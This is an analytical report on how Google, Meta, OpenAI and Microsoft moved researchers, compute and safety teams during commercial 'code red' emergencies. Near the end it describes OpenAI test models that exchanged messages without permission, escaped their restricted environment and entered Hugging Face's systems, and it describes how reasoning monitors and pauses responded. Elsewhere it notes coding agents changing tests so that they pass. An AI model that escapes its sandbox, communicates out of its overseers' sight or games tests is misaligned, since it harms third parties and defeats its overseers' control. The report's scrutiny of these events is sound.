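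OpenAI's first release took ten days, and the others took between 68 and 282. The three fastest, OpenAI's release, Llama 4 and Bard, depended on models that were finished or well advanced when the order came.

No company that started behind caught up in less than nine months. Five rows of the table give a time to a competitive model, but Google's code red and its merger both led to Gemini Ultra, and GPT-5.2 owed little to OpenAI's code red. Without GPT-5.2, there are three models, which took from 282 to 512 days. Three is too few to show whether hiring, merging or reassigning is fastest, especially since people with the know-how became easier to hire between 2023 and 2025.

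The columns about people are almost empty. The only percentage is Meta's 9%, and most of that group were engineers who wrote training puzzles. The best-dated case of a researcher changing work is Yuandong Tian, whom Meta asked to help with Llama 4 within about 11 days of DeepSeek's release. David Silver's move to Gemini has no such date. So a researcher can start on something new within days, but we don't know how many did or how long they took to become useful.

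### Chips, code and command

Reassigned researchers need chips before they can test anything. Frontier training runs occupy thousands of chips for months, and leaders have usually promised the rest to other teams. A manager can reassign a person with an email, but has to take chips for that person from someone else. If a team grows from 50 people to 100 without getting more chips, it can still run only as many experiments as before. The new people then help only if they choose better experiments or make the existing ones run more efficiently. The same would be true of a safety team that gained people but no chips.

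Google faced this problem before it merged Brain and DeepMind. Meta tried to avoid it in 2025 by promising its new lab ample compute, but the first models to benefit fully came out more than 15 months later.

Code is the next obstacle. To train a model, a team needs programs that prepare the data, spread the calculation across many chips, save progress and test the result. Two labs in the same company may have built these programs separately, with different file formats and ways of recovering from a failed chip, so a researcher who moves between them can't simply bring an experiment along. Brain and DeepMind at least shared the software library JAX. Meta's new lab rebuilt its software, which took up some of the nine months before Muse Spark.

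Even with chips and working code, new arrivals need someone to decide what they should do. A researcher can't act on a priority like "ChatGPT comes first" without knowing which fault to fix, who must approve a change and who decides when two teams want the same chips. OpenAI used daily calls to handle these questions. At Meta, someone working on Llama in the summer of 2025 went through three reorganizations in 84 days, and each could have reopened questions that the previous one had settled.

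### Microsoft moved a whole lab

Microsoft provides a check on these explanations from outside the three companies. Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2024) describes a lab founded in October 2023 to work on small language models, training methods and AI agents. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who helped organize the lab, estimates that it had about 50 people. In *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), he explains that after ChatGPT, a researcher working alone was too slow and couldn't build comparisons strong enough to show that an idea was worth pursuing. So the lab was also a response to ChatGPT, founded about ten months after its release.

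In early September 2026 Microsoft moved the lab into Microsoft AI, a much larger division whose leaders came from the start-up Inflection. Langford accepts that combining the groups could have made sense, since each was ahead in some areas, but he objects that Microsoft AI's philosophy was "scaling, and aggressively not research". He uses "scaling" to mean building larger models, which in practice leaves most people collecting and refining data. He had been working on new designs and training methods but couldn't get them used or even seriously considered. He had left the company by mid-November. He writes that every other founding leader of the lab seems to have reached a similar conclusion.

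Microsoft's account is different. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) cites the lab's web page, updated on 14 September, which states that the lab would continue its research on agents and models inside Microsoft AI. Both accounts could be right, because much of the lab worked on agents, which Microsoft AI may well have wanted, while Langford belonged to a New York group looking for new fundamental capabilities.

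Langford also has an interest in the scientific dispute, because he co-authored a paper on one of the designs, the full-bandwidth transformer. According to EconoTimes, the paper reports that models with one billion parameters matched or nearly matched standard ones trained on about 50% more text. That would be a large saving if it held for frontier models, which are far bigger. Langford cites experiments at ByteDance that suggest even larger gains. But executives with limited chips could reasonably prefer scaling, and Langford concedes that its returns are far more predictable for a business.

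The Microsoft case fits the explanations fairly well, though much of the evidence comes from one unhappy participant. Langford says compute was "an often-severe bottleneck" even before the transfer. He knew of at least four separate efforts at Microsoft to build a pipeline for creating models, and the whole research organization could see the code for only one of them. The transfer was quick, but the disagreement about direction remained and, within about ten weeks, had contributed to the departure of one of the lab's founders.

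Departures do more damage than the number of people lost would suggest, because researchers take with them the unpublished knowledge that Meta paid so much for in 2025. Reassigning researchers against their wishes also risks sending them to a rival, where they can often continue the work they had to drop.

### What a change of subject costs a researcher

Researchers who stay have to learn the new subject. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of such moves, analysed about 26 million scientific papers and more than a million US patents. The study compared the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited in recent work, and scored the difference from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap). It then measured how often papers with each score were among the most cited 5% in their field and year.

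About 7.4% of the papers that stayed closest to their authors' earlier work reached that group, compared with about 2.2% of those that moved furthest from it. The gap has grown over the past five decades and appears in nearly every field and at every career stage.

Hill and colleagues found that the penalty was also substantial when outside events prompted the move, including the retraction of work that researchers had relied on and the arrival of COVID-19. They looked at these cases because researchers may change subject when their old work is going badly, and then the move didn't cause the poor results. Of these events, the pandemic is the closest to a code red, since many scientists changed subject at once, for an urgent reason, with public support.

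In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft praised the data but thought the paper explored the benefits of changing direction too little. The reviewer also questioned the score's use of journals instead of fields to measure distance, and suggested that the timing of rewards and changes in what journal editors want might explain part of the pattern.

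While the pivot penalty concerns how well researchers do after they change topics, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the Harvard economist Kyle Myers, examines what it takes to get them to change. Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes issues calls for research on topics it chooses and sets money aside for them. Scientists can apply for this money or propose their own topic as usual. Myers compared calls with different budgets and different distances from each scientist's earlier work to estimate how much money would compensate for a given change of topic.

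The main analysis covers about 20 million pairings of scientists with funding calls. On average, a scientist applied to about one call in 1,800. Similarity to their past work affected which calls scientists chose far more than the budget did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile. Myers found that one standard deviation more similarity was worth about as much to scientists as a fourfold increase in funding. A draft abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) gave that increase as an extra $1 million a year.

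One standard deviation is a fairly small change. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and might next work on a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV, or a new way of tracking genetic changes in viruses. Each project in that sequence is about one standard deviation from the one before it, and an outsider might struggle to see why any of them would need four times the money.

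The estimate could be somewhat too high. NIH staff told Myers that they often used these calls for areas with few active grants, and scientists may have been avoiding those areas for other reasons. Myers also found signs that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, a benefit that may more than cover the extra cost. A company that asks for volunteers before ordering transfers might benefit in the same way, if its best people find the new problem interesting.

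Neither study applies directly to an AI lab. The scientists in Myers's data could ignore a funding call without risking their jobs, whereas Meta could tell its engineers that their transfers weren't optional. Even so, reluctance to move led to resignations and expensive retention grants at Meta. Comparing those grants with Myers's $1 million would be misleading, because the grants were personal pay and his figure is laboratory funding.

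Many moves inside an AI company also require less change than they seem to. Biologists who change fields may need new equipment that costs more than $100,000 apiece. An AI researcher who leaves one language model project for another will probably use the same kind of chips and similar programming tools. Even Silver's move from game-playing systems to Gemini let him use his knowledge of reinforcement learning, which companies also use to train language models. Citations are a poor measure of what a company wants in an emergency, because a researcher who spends two months making a chatbot more reliable may do what the company needs without publishing anything.

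The pivot penalty therefore probably overstates how much researchers are set back by moving between language model teams. It's a better guide to moves into a new specialty, where judgement about which questions are worth asking takes longest to acquire. Hill and colleagues found the penalty among collaborators as well as researchers working alone, so working in a team doesn't solve the problem.

### Brooks's law

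Newcomers also take up other people's time. In 1975 Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". He called this an outrageous oversimplification, but argued that new people need time to learn the project and have to be taught by the people already doing the work. The number of pairs of people who may need to communicate also grows faster than the team, from 45 pairs among 10 people to 190 among 20.

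Whether a surge of new researchers helps a team can depend on how long they take to learn the work. Suppose Larkmoor, the invented company from earlier, adds ten researchers to a team of ten for an eight-week surge. Until they have learned the work, the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up 30% of an experienced colleague's time. If learning takes the full eight weeks, the team loses 10 × 0.3 × 8 = 24 person-weeks, and the surge ends just as the newcomers become useful. If learning takes two weeks, the team loses 6 person-weeks and then gains 10 × 6 = 60, for a net gain of 54.

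Most of the later evidence comes from open-source software, where anyone can see who changed which piece of code. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether the output of these projects grows faster than their teams. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), a paper in that dispute, is named partly after Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that people achieve less individually as their group gets larger. In one of its estimates, the number of commits (saved changes to the code) per active developer is proportional to team size to the power of −0.24. At that rate, doubling a team reduces each person's output by about 15% but raises the total by about 69%. Team size explained only 16% of the variation between observations, so plenty of large teams did well.

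Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tried to find out why the studies disagreed. They started with 125 million repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that only 1.4% were original, collaborative projects. Most of the rest were personal, inactive or tiny projects, copies of other projects, or not really software. They chose 201 active projects, with team sizes spread from two people to about 1,700, and compared eight measures of productivity. Individual productivity fell strongly as teams grew, and changes in how people worked together could explain this. Gote and colleagues also showed that less careful choices of data and method could produce the opposite result.

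The way a team divides its work may matter as much as its size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reviews research in which productivity was higher when a few developers did most of the work and others contributed occasionally. Brooks had recommended a similar "surgical team", in which one expert does the central task and everyone else assists. Meta's 2025 arrangement, with TBD Lab at the centre, resembled this.

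Studies of this kind are sensitive to technical choices, such as which tool is used to extract the data. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three influential studies of software projects with four extraction tools. Two of the three overall conclusions held with every tool, but some underlying measurements differed substantially. The direction of the team-size result is therefore more trustworthy than any exact percentage.

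None of this research directly tests Brooks's law, which is about adding people to a late project. Open-source contributors also choose their own projects and hours, and many contribute only occasionally. At an AI lab, a researcher might spend a week deciding to change one line, which would add almost nothing to a count of commits.

The mechanism still seems relevant, and it suggests that extra people should help some kinds of work more than others. Ten engineers can fix ten separate faults in ChatGPT with little coordination, but they can't divide a single training run that way, because one person's change to the data or the design affects everyone else's results. That would help explain why OpenAI's surge was better suited to product fixes than to a new frontier model.

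### Do AI agents shorten the learning period?

The data in Hill's and Myers's studies predate the AI agents that now write much of the code at these companies. If an agent can explain an unfamiliar codebase, a newcomer needs less of a colleague's time, and Larkmoor's eight weeks might become two.

Langford estimates that Anthropic's Claude made him ten to 100 times more productive as a software engineer, though he acknowledges that other people seem to see much smaller gains. He used it to prepare a new release of Vowpal Wabbit, a machine-learning program, and dealt with about 150 issues, many of them old. He did this in his spare time while learning to use the agents, and he knew little about the project's automated testing system when he started. In his experience, agents are very good at finding their way around unfamiliar code, which would take a person hours.

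But Langford was the program's principal developer, so he already knew what good work on it looked like. He warns that agents sometimes avoid a difficult problem by changing a test so that it passes, or by treating a symptom instead of the underlying bug. An expert may be more likely to notice this than someone who joined the project last week. He also found agents weaker on core systems, where they have fewer examples to learn from. A feature for saving a job and resuming it later took him a month of intermittent effort. The software for training frontier models is mostly secret, so agents may help newcomers least with the systems that are hardest to learn.

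Meta's experience in 2026 is less encouraging than Langford's. Its code changes multiplied, but improvements that reached users grew far more slowly. This suggests that writing code was no longer the main constraint, but it doesn't measure how quickly anyone learned a new job. The draft also disrupted so much else that the gap can't be attributed entirely to agents. It would be more useful to compare how long researchers take to run their first worthwhile experiment on a new team with and without agents, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

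## What happened to safety staff during the commercial emergencies?

Between December 2022 and June 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI each broke up at least one team that worked on safety or responsible AI. Most of the people on those teams stayed at the same company under a new manager, often doing different work. The clearer losses were in reviewers' power to hold back a release and researchers' access to compute. The companies don't publish comparable counts of safety staff, so it's impossible to say whether they had more or fewer people on safety work at the end of the period than at the start.

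| Date | Staff affected | Size | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google trust and safety | | Some to AI products, until May 2023 |
| November 2023 | Meta's Responsible AI team | | Mostly generative AI products; the rest to AI infrastructure |
| January 2024 | Google's responsible innovation team | About 30 | 90% to trust and safety |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | | Google DeepMind |
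| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team | About 25 at closure | Other OpenAI teams |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | | Other OpenAI jobs, or out of the company |
| October 2025 | Meta's risk division | | Meta eliminated jobs |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI's mission alignment team | 7 | Other OpenAI teams |

### Google lowered its standard for release

Google's code red took some trust and safety staff away from their usual work, and Grant and Metz did not report who covered that work. Some of these staff may have spent the five months testing chatbots for abuse, which would still be safety work.

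Much more is known about Google's ethics reviewers. Any team could ask them for advice under the company's AI Principles. Google said the reviewers weighed a technology's benefits and harms, consulted specialists in areas such as privacy and security, and decided whether the company should go ahead. If a case might affect several products, a council of senior executives decided. But two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google's cloud business, except on sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children.

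Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers for an investigation that Insurance Journal also published as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told a meeting of the responsible innovation group, which was in charge of upholding Google's AI principles, that the company might have to compromise to release products faster. Google scored products for readiness in several categories, and engineers still had to reach 100% on some of them, including child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said "we might be at 80, 85 percent" and that this could be enough for a launch.

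Google's "green lane" for AI products put pressure on the same reviewers to approve them faster. Google also planned to let product teams do some reviews themselves and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept, according to a presentation that The New York Times reviewed.

Bard was the first big test of the new standard. In February 2023, an employee called it "worse than useless" in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed, and asked the company not to launch it. In March, members of Gennai's team said in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the reviewers. She replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. By her account, she added to their list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with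 stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

On either account, the reviewers advised against the release and more senior people went ahead with it. Executives had always been able to decide difficult cases, but the lower bar for fairness was new, and the person who announced it presented it as necessary for moving quickly. This case is the best evidence from any of the three companies that a commercial emergency directly weakened safety work.

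Staff responsible for safety and ethics also told Bloomberg that they had been told not to get in the way of generative AI products or try to kill them. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams. In January 2023, its parent company had cut about 12,000 jobs, including those of at least three people on Google's responsible AI team, one of whom was the head of governance and programs. But some Google employees thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

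### Google moved its responsibility teams closer to the models, then away

Gennai left in January 2024, and Google split up the responsible innovation team. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that about 90% of the team's roughly 30 members moved to trust and safety, part of the global affairs division. Google apparently laid no one off. In WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a spokesperson said the team's work would continue, while some employees wondered whether Google could live up to its own priorities. Earlier that month, Pichai had put responsible AI development at the top of the company's list for 2024.

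Three months later, Pichai moved the responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind. In a memo to staff, *Building for our AI future*, he wrote that he wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had also recently moved other responsibility teams into its central trust and safety group, where it was investing more in testing. It was standardizing launch requirements for AI features and expanding red teaming, in which staff attack a product to find its weaknesses. These measures could have repaired some of the damage of 2023, since a standard requirement is harder to skip than a voluntary review. But Pichai introduced all these changes as a way to improve "velocity and execution", and the reviewers had already been worried about faster releases.

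Google later reversed at least part of the arrangement. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, August 2026) reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move from Google DeepMind to global affairs, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and be less able to find dangers in new models. If responsibility staff needed to be close to the models in 2024, it's hard to see why that would have changed by 2026.

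### Meta put its Responsible AI staff into product work

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, nine months after creating its generative AI product group. Verdict reported that most members joined that group and the rest went to AI infrastructure, as part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI. Some of their colleagues had lost their jobs earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. TechTarget called the breakup controversial and noted that it came as pressure for AI regulation was growing.

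Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said the company would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development". He added that the team's former members would keep supporting this work across Meta, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. The change may have both given the group building Llama people who had spent years thinking about harm and removed a central team that could examine the group's work from outside. Which effect mattered more depends on what those people were doing six months later, which Meta hasn't disclosed.

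The jobs that Meta cut from its risk division in October 2025 are easier to classify as a loss of safety staff than transfers to product teams are, because a specialist who transfers can still warn colleagues about a danger. Reviews are meant to delay some launches, so a company that wants faster decisions has a reason to cut reviewers even when it hasn't declared an emergency.

If Orosz's estimates are roughly right, Meta's 2026 reassignment of engineers took far more people from protective work, because it drew on the company's security teams. Most of those engineers protected Meta's apps and accounts, though, so they weren't doing AI safety work in the usual sense.

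### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the closest thing to a planned redirection of researchers to safety before 2026. In July 2023 the company announced that it would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it at great scale on alignment research. First it needed a way to train a model on tasks that people find hard to judge. It would then search the model for bad behaviour, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods caught them. This work required large amounts of compute, which was probably a greater need than staff.

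Most of the new team's founding members already worked on alignment, so for them it was a reorganization. Jan Leike, who had been leading alignment at OpenAI, said that most of his previous team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). Other members moved to alignment from different work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, made alignment his core research focus and led the team with Leike, and some researchers came from elsewhere in the company. OpenAI also appealed to outside machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment, telling them that "this is your time to make the switch".

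The best-known part of the announcement was OpenAI's pledge to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. OpenAI specified a share, a starting date, a period and a purpose, but almost nothing else that a manager would need to draw up a budget.

OpenAI didn't define "secured", which might mean only chips already running or might include chips under contract for later delivery. Nor did it clearly say who would get the compute. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but also expected many teams to contribute, so on a strict reading it promised the compute for the problem rather than for that team. Most people outside the company, and apparently inside it, thought the compute was for the team.

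The promise also had no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites someone familiar with the team's work, who said the researchers never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Alignment's share of compute depends heavily on how the promise is read. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023 and doubled its supply every year. A fifth of the original supply, or 2,000 chips, would be 10% of the company's chips by July 2024 but only 1.25% of its 160,000 chips by July 2027. OpenAI could give alignment that little and still keep a promise widely remembered as "20%". Under the 5% reading, the team would get 500 chips in its first year, or 2.5% of the company's chips at the end of that year.

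### What the team received

Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the team never got close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It had an ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, but leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and others helped make the decisions. A team member quoted by OODA Loop said the company often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

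In an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing and said the commitment had never been realistic. Researchers thought OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, but the company disputes this.

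A figure of 1% or 2% is consistent with OpenAI's promise if most of the compute was due in the fourth year. But the company closed the team after ten months, so any compute it was saving for that year never reached the people who had joined because of the promise. Leike told The New Yorker that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". The team published research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

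Competition from other companies may not have been the main cause of the team's chip shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then rehired him within days. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, never came back to work, and he was the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Another source said the trouble had begun at the start, which would mean the board fight made an existing problem worse. In either account, a planned four-year research programme depended heavily on one executive's influence.

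Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would fold the team into broader research efforts, according to Goldman (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight other safety researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left OpenAI by late August.

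Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended a different approach to safety, with "a very tight feedback loop" between safety and capabilities work, more testing of models under development, and less theory about future ones. This is reasonable, and many safety researchers also prefer to work on real models. But the Superalignment team had planned to experiment on them too, and had asked for the compute to do it.

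### How the promise changed

In a letter to Altman in the summer of 2024, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked what steps OpenAI was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing to safety research, or what the real percentage was. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that the company would uphold its promise over multiple years. Altman then described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

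Altman's version covers safety efforts across the company, which include much more than superintelligence alignment. Checking ChatGPT for harmful medical advice would count, for example, but it has little to do with systems more intelligent than people. His version also drops the words "secured to date", so a casual reader would think he was offering a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. The original promise covered a fifth of what the company had in July 2023. OpenAI gave the senators no figures that would let anyone check either version.

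Alignment research at OpenAI continued after the Superalignment team ended. In April 2026, a member of the company's alignment team who posts as roon wrote that it was "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs" at OpenAI. According to roon, the team looks for deception in models, trains them to confess misbehaviour and monitors their reasoning, and this work is as relevant to the gravest risks as the original team's was. Roon knows the team's resources at first hand but has a reason to speak well of it. Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of the company, accepts that the work is real and worth doing, but he regards most of it as improving the behaviour of current models and doubts that it would be enough for superintelligence.

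If roon is right, alignment researchers at OpenAI may have had more compute in 2026 than in 2023, which a list of closed teams would not show.

### OpenAI's smaller closures

In late 2024, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the company let members look for other jobs internally, but she left because she didn't see one that would let her continue the work she cared about, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. Although Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, her account of the closure is specific and unsurprising. It also shows that "reassigned" can mean staff were offered a chance to move, which the most committed people may turn down.

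OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026, while its code red over ChatGPT was still in force. The team had seven employees, all of whom moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". OpenAI described the team's purpose as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*), but the team seems to have spent much of its time explaining the company's mission to employees and the public. The date is the only thing connecting the closure to the code red, and seven people would have made little difference to ChatGPT. OpenAI reportedly closed its Preparedness team later, in the summer (OECD, 2026, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*).

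### Do commercial emergencies drain safety work?

Safety teams were insecure even before ChatGPT, so panic about rivals, which many critics blame for their treatment in these cases, can't be the whole explanation. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics experts, in September 2022. It expected to find other roles for most of them but didn't guarantee jobs for all, according to Fortune (2022). Meta was also moving its AI teams closer to its product groups that year, and *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* noted that it wasn't the first large company to do so. When Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023, it was continuing that policy.

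Google's troubles also began before its code red. It pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team, in December 2020 and February 2021 after a dispute over research. It then pledged to double its AI ethics staff. A year later, Tech Brew (2022) found that the company had given few details, and a former team member said that no amount of staff or money would change "the power dynamics". Another former employee told Bloomberg that managers had treated work on fairness as a distraction from "real work", to the point that it affected a performance review.

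The teams were also very small. Of those closed or divided during this period, the three whose sizes are known had about 62 people in total, while Meta drafted 7,000 in a few weeks of 2026. No company could have staffed a commercial emergency from groups of this size. If executives wanted anything from these teams, it was more likely their chips, or an end to their objections, than their labour. This is consistent with staff complaints, which were mostly about losing influence over releases at Google and losing access to compute at OpenAI.

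The evidence is also biased toward closures. Reporters write about companies that close a safety team, but rarely about companies that add 20 people to an existing one. Google's extra spending on testing in 2024 and the growth that roon describes at OpenAI got much less attention than the closures, and both are hard to measure from outside.

So the inference is partly right. Google's code red lowered its standard for releasing products, and Meta moved responsible AI staff to work its leaders considered urgent. OpenAI's closures have less to do with any emergency. At all three companies, safety teams were already weak, and an emergency gave executives another reason to overrule or rearrange them.

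### Weaker review or earlier advice?

Companies that put safety staff into product teams argue that the staff will be present when engineers make the important choices. Suppose a reviewer at Larkmoor, the invented company, joins its chatbot team. She might now see a dangerous feature in its first week, when it takes an afternoon to change, instead of a week before launch, when nobody wants to hear about it. But her new manager may lose a bonus if the launch is late, so she may learn to raise only objections he will accept.

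An organization chart looks the same whether moving safety reviewers into a product team makes them more useful or weakens them. A record of their objections would be more informative if it included when they first saw each product, what they asked for and what happened next. If reviewers get involved earlier after a transfer and users find fewer serious faults after release, the reviewers are probably doing more good in the product team. If they raise as many objections as before but executives accept fewer, the transfer has weakened them. Fewer objections could mean either that the products are safer or that reviewers are afraid to object, so the record would have to be read alongside anonymous staff surveys.

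It would also help to know who sets the reviewer's pay, whether she can appeal to someone without a launch target, and how much of her week still goes to safety. None of the three companies publishes this for the staff it moved. Evidence on compute is also missing, and OpenAI could provide it even more simply by publishing how many chip-hours its alignment researchers have used each quarter since July 2023.

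Bard is the only release for which much of this information is public. In March 2023, Google's reviewers were outside the product team. They examined the chatbot before launch, objected in writing and had an executive who could take the objection to the top of the company. Google released Bard anyway, so the separate reporting line let the reviewers raise their objection but didn't give them the power to stop the launch.

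## What moved when the emergency was a safety failure?

In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their restricted environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day a security alert led it to the problem. It then paused part of its training for two weeks, delayed its next model, and gave safety work more compute and more people. The known figures cover chips and engineers, but none shows how many researchers took up alignment.

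### The first warnings came in May

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an AI agent was exchanging messages with other agents without permission, and that some agents were getting onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced the activity to agents but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing. The leaders handling that incident didn't know the agents had been communicating, or didn't understand what it meant.

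Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, and the company reacted that day, about eight weeks after the first warning. It connected the alert to Hugging Face on 20 July and said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Extra safety researchers would probably not have shortened those eight weeks, because staff had already noticed the behaviour. Apparently the information never reached anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. It also had software that checks models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

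Many employees were also worried about the general pace of development. In July, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter asking government and industry to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Some people in the industry thought the letter had directly caused the training pauses that followed (Fortune, 2026). That seems unlikely for OpenAI's first pause, which began the day after the alert. Roon, who works on OpenAI's alignment team, wrote that next time they should slow down "proactively", before a loss of control.

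### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service for running code during training, then brought it back with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026). It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed each project before it could resume. In its July disclosure, OpenAI said it was accepting these controls "at the cost of research velocity".

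The two-week pause was narrower than it sounds. It covered only reinforcement learning, and only for the latest models that OpenAI intended to release.

On the evening of 6 August OpenAI also concluded that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, its next model. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. "Critical" is a term from the company's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules from December 2023 for measuring dangerous abilities and responding to them. A model counts as critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

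| Date in 2026 | Days after 20 July | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 0 | Shut down a training service and began a two-week pause in some training |
| 7 August | 18 | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | 29 | Described the pause and the new monitoring, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | 39 | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | 43 | Rated Astra as critical |
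| 3 September | 45 | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| September | | Paused a second time |
| November | | Released GPT-6.2 Astra, after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra |

The run that restarted on 28 August was probably the "largest planned" run that OpenAI had described as on hold ten days earlier. If so, OpenAI delayed its most ambitious training by at most 39 days. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements, and adds that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

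OpenAI has given different explanations of what it was responding to. Its representatives told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Altman said that the company's most powerful models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than expected. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, names the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as the two developments that made the work urgent. The shutdown of 20 July clearly had a single cause, though the safeguards as a whole may well have had several.

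### Where did the chips go?

OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on how the August restrictions affected its use of chips. The Next Web reports that in the week after 7 August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

Those percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in OpenAI's analysis. Of every 1,000 chips, roughly 255 would have been used for Astra before the restrictions and 104 afterwards. The number used for other models would have risen from 745 to 873, so the total would have fallen only to 977.

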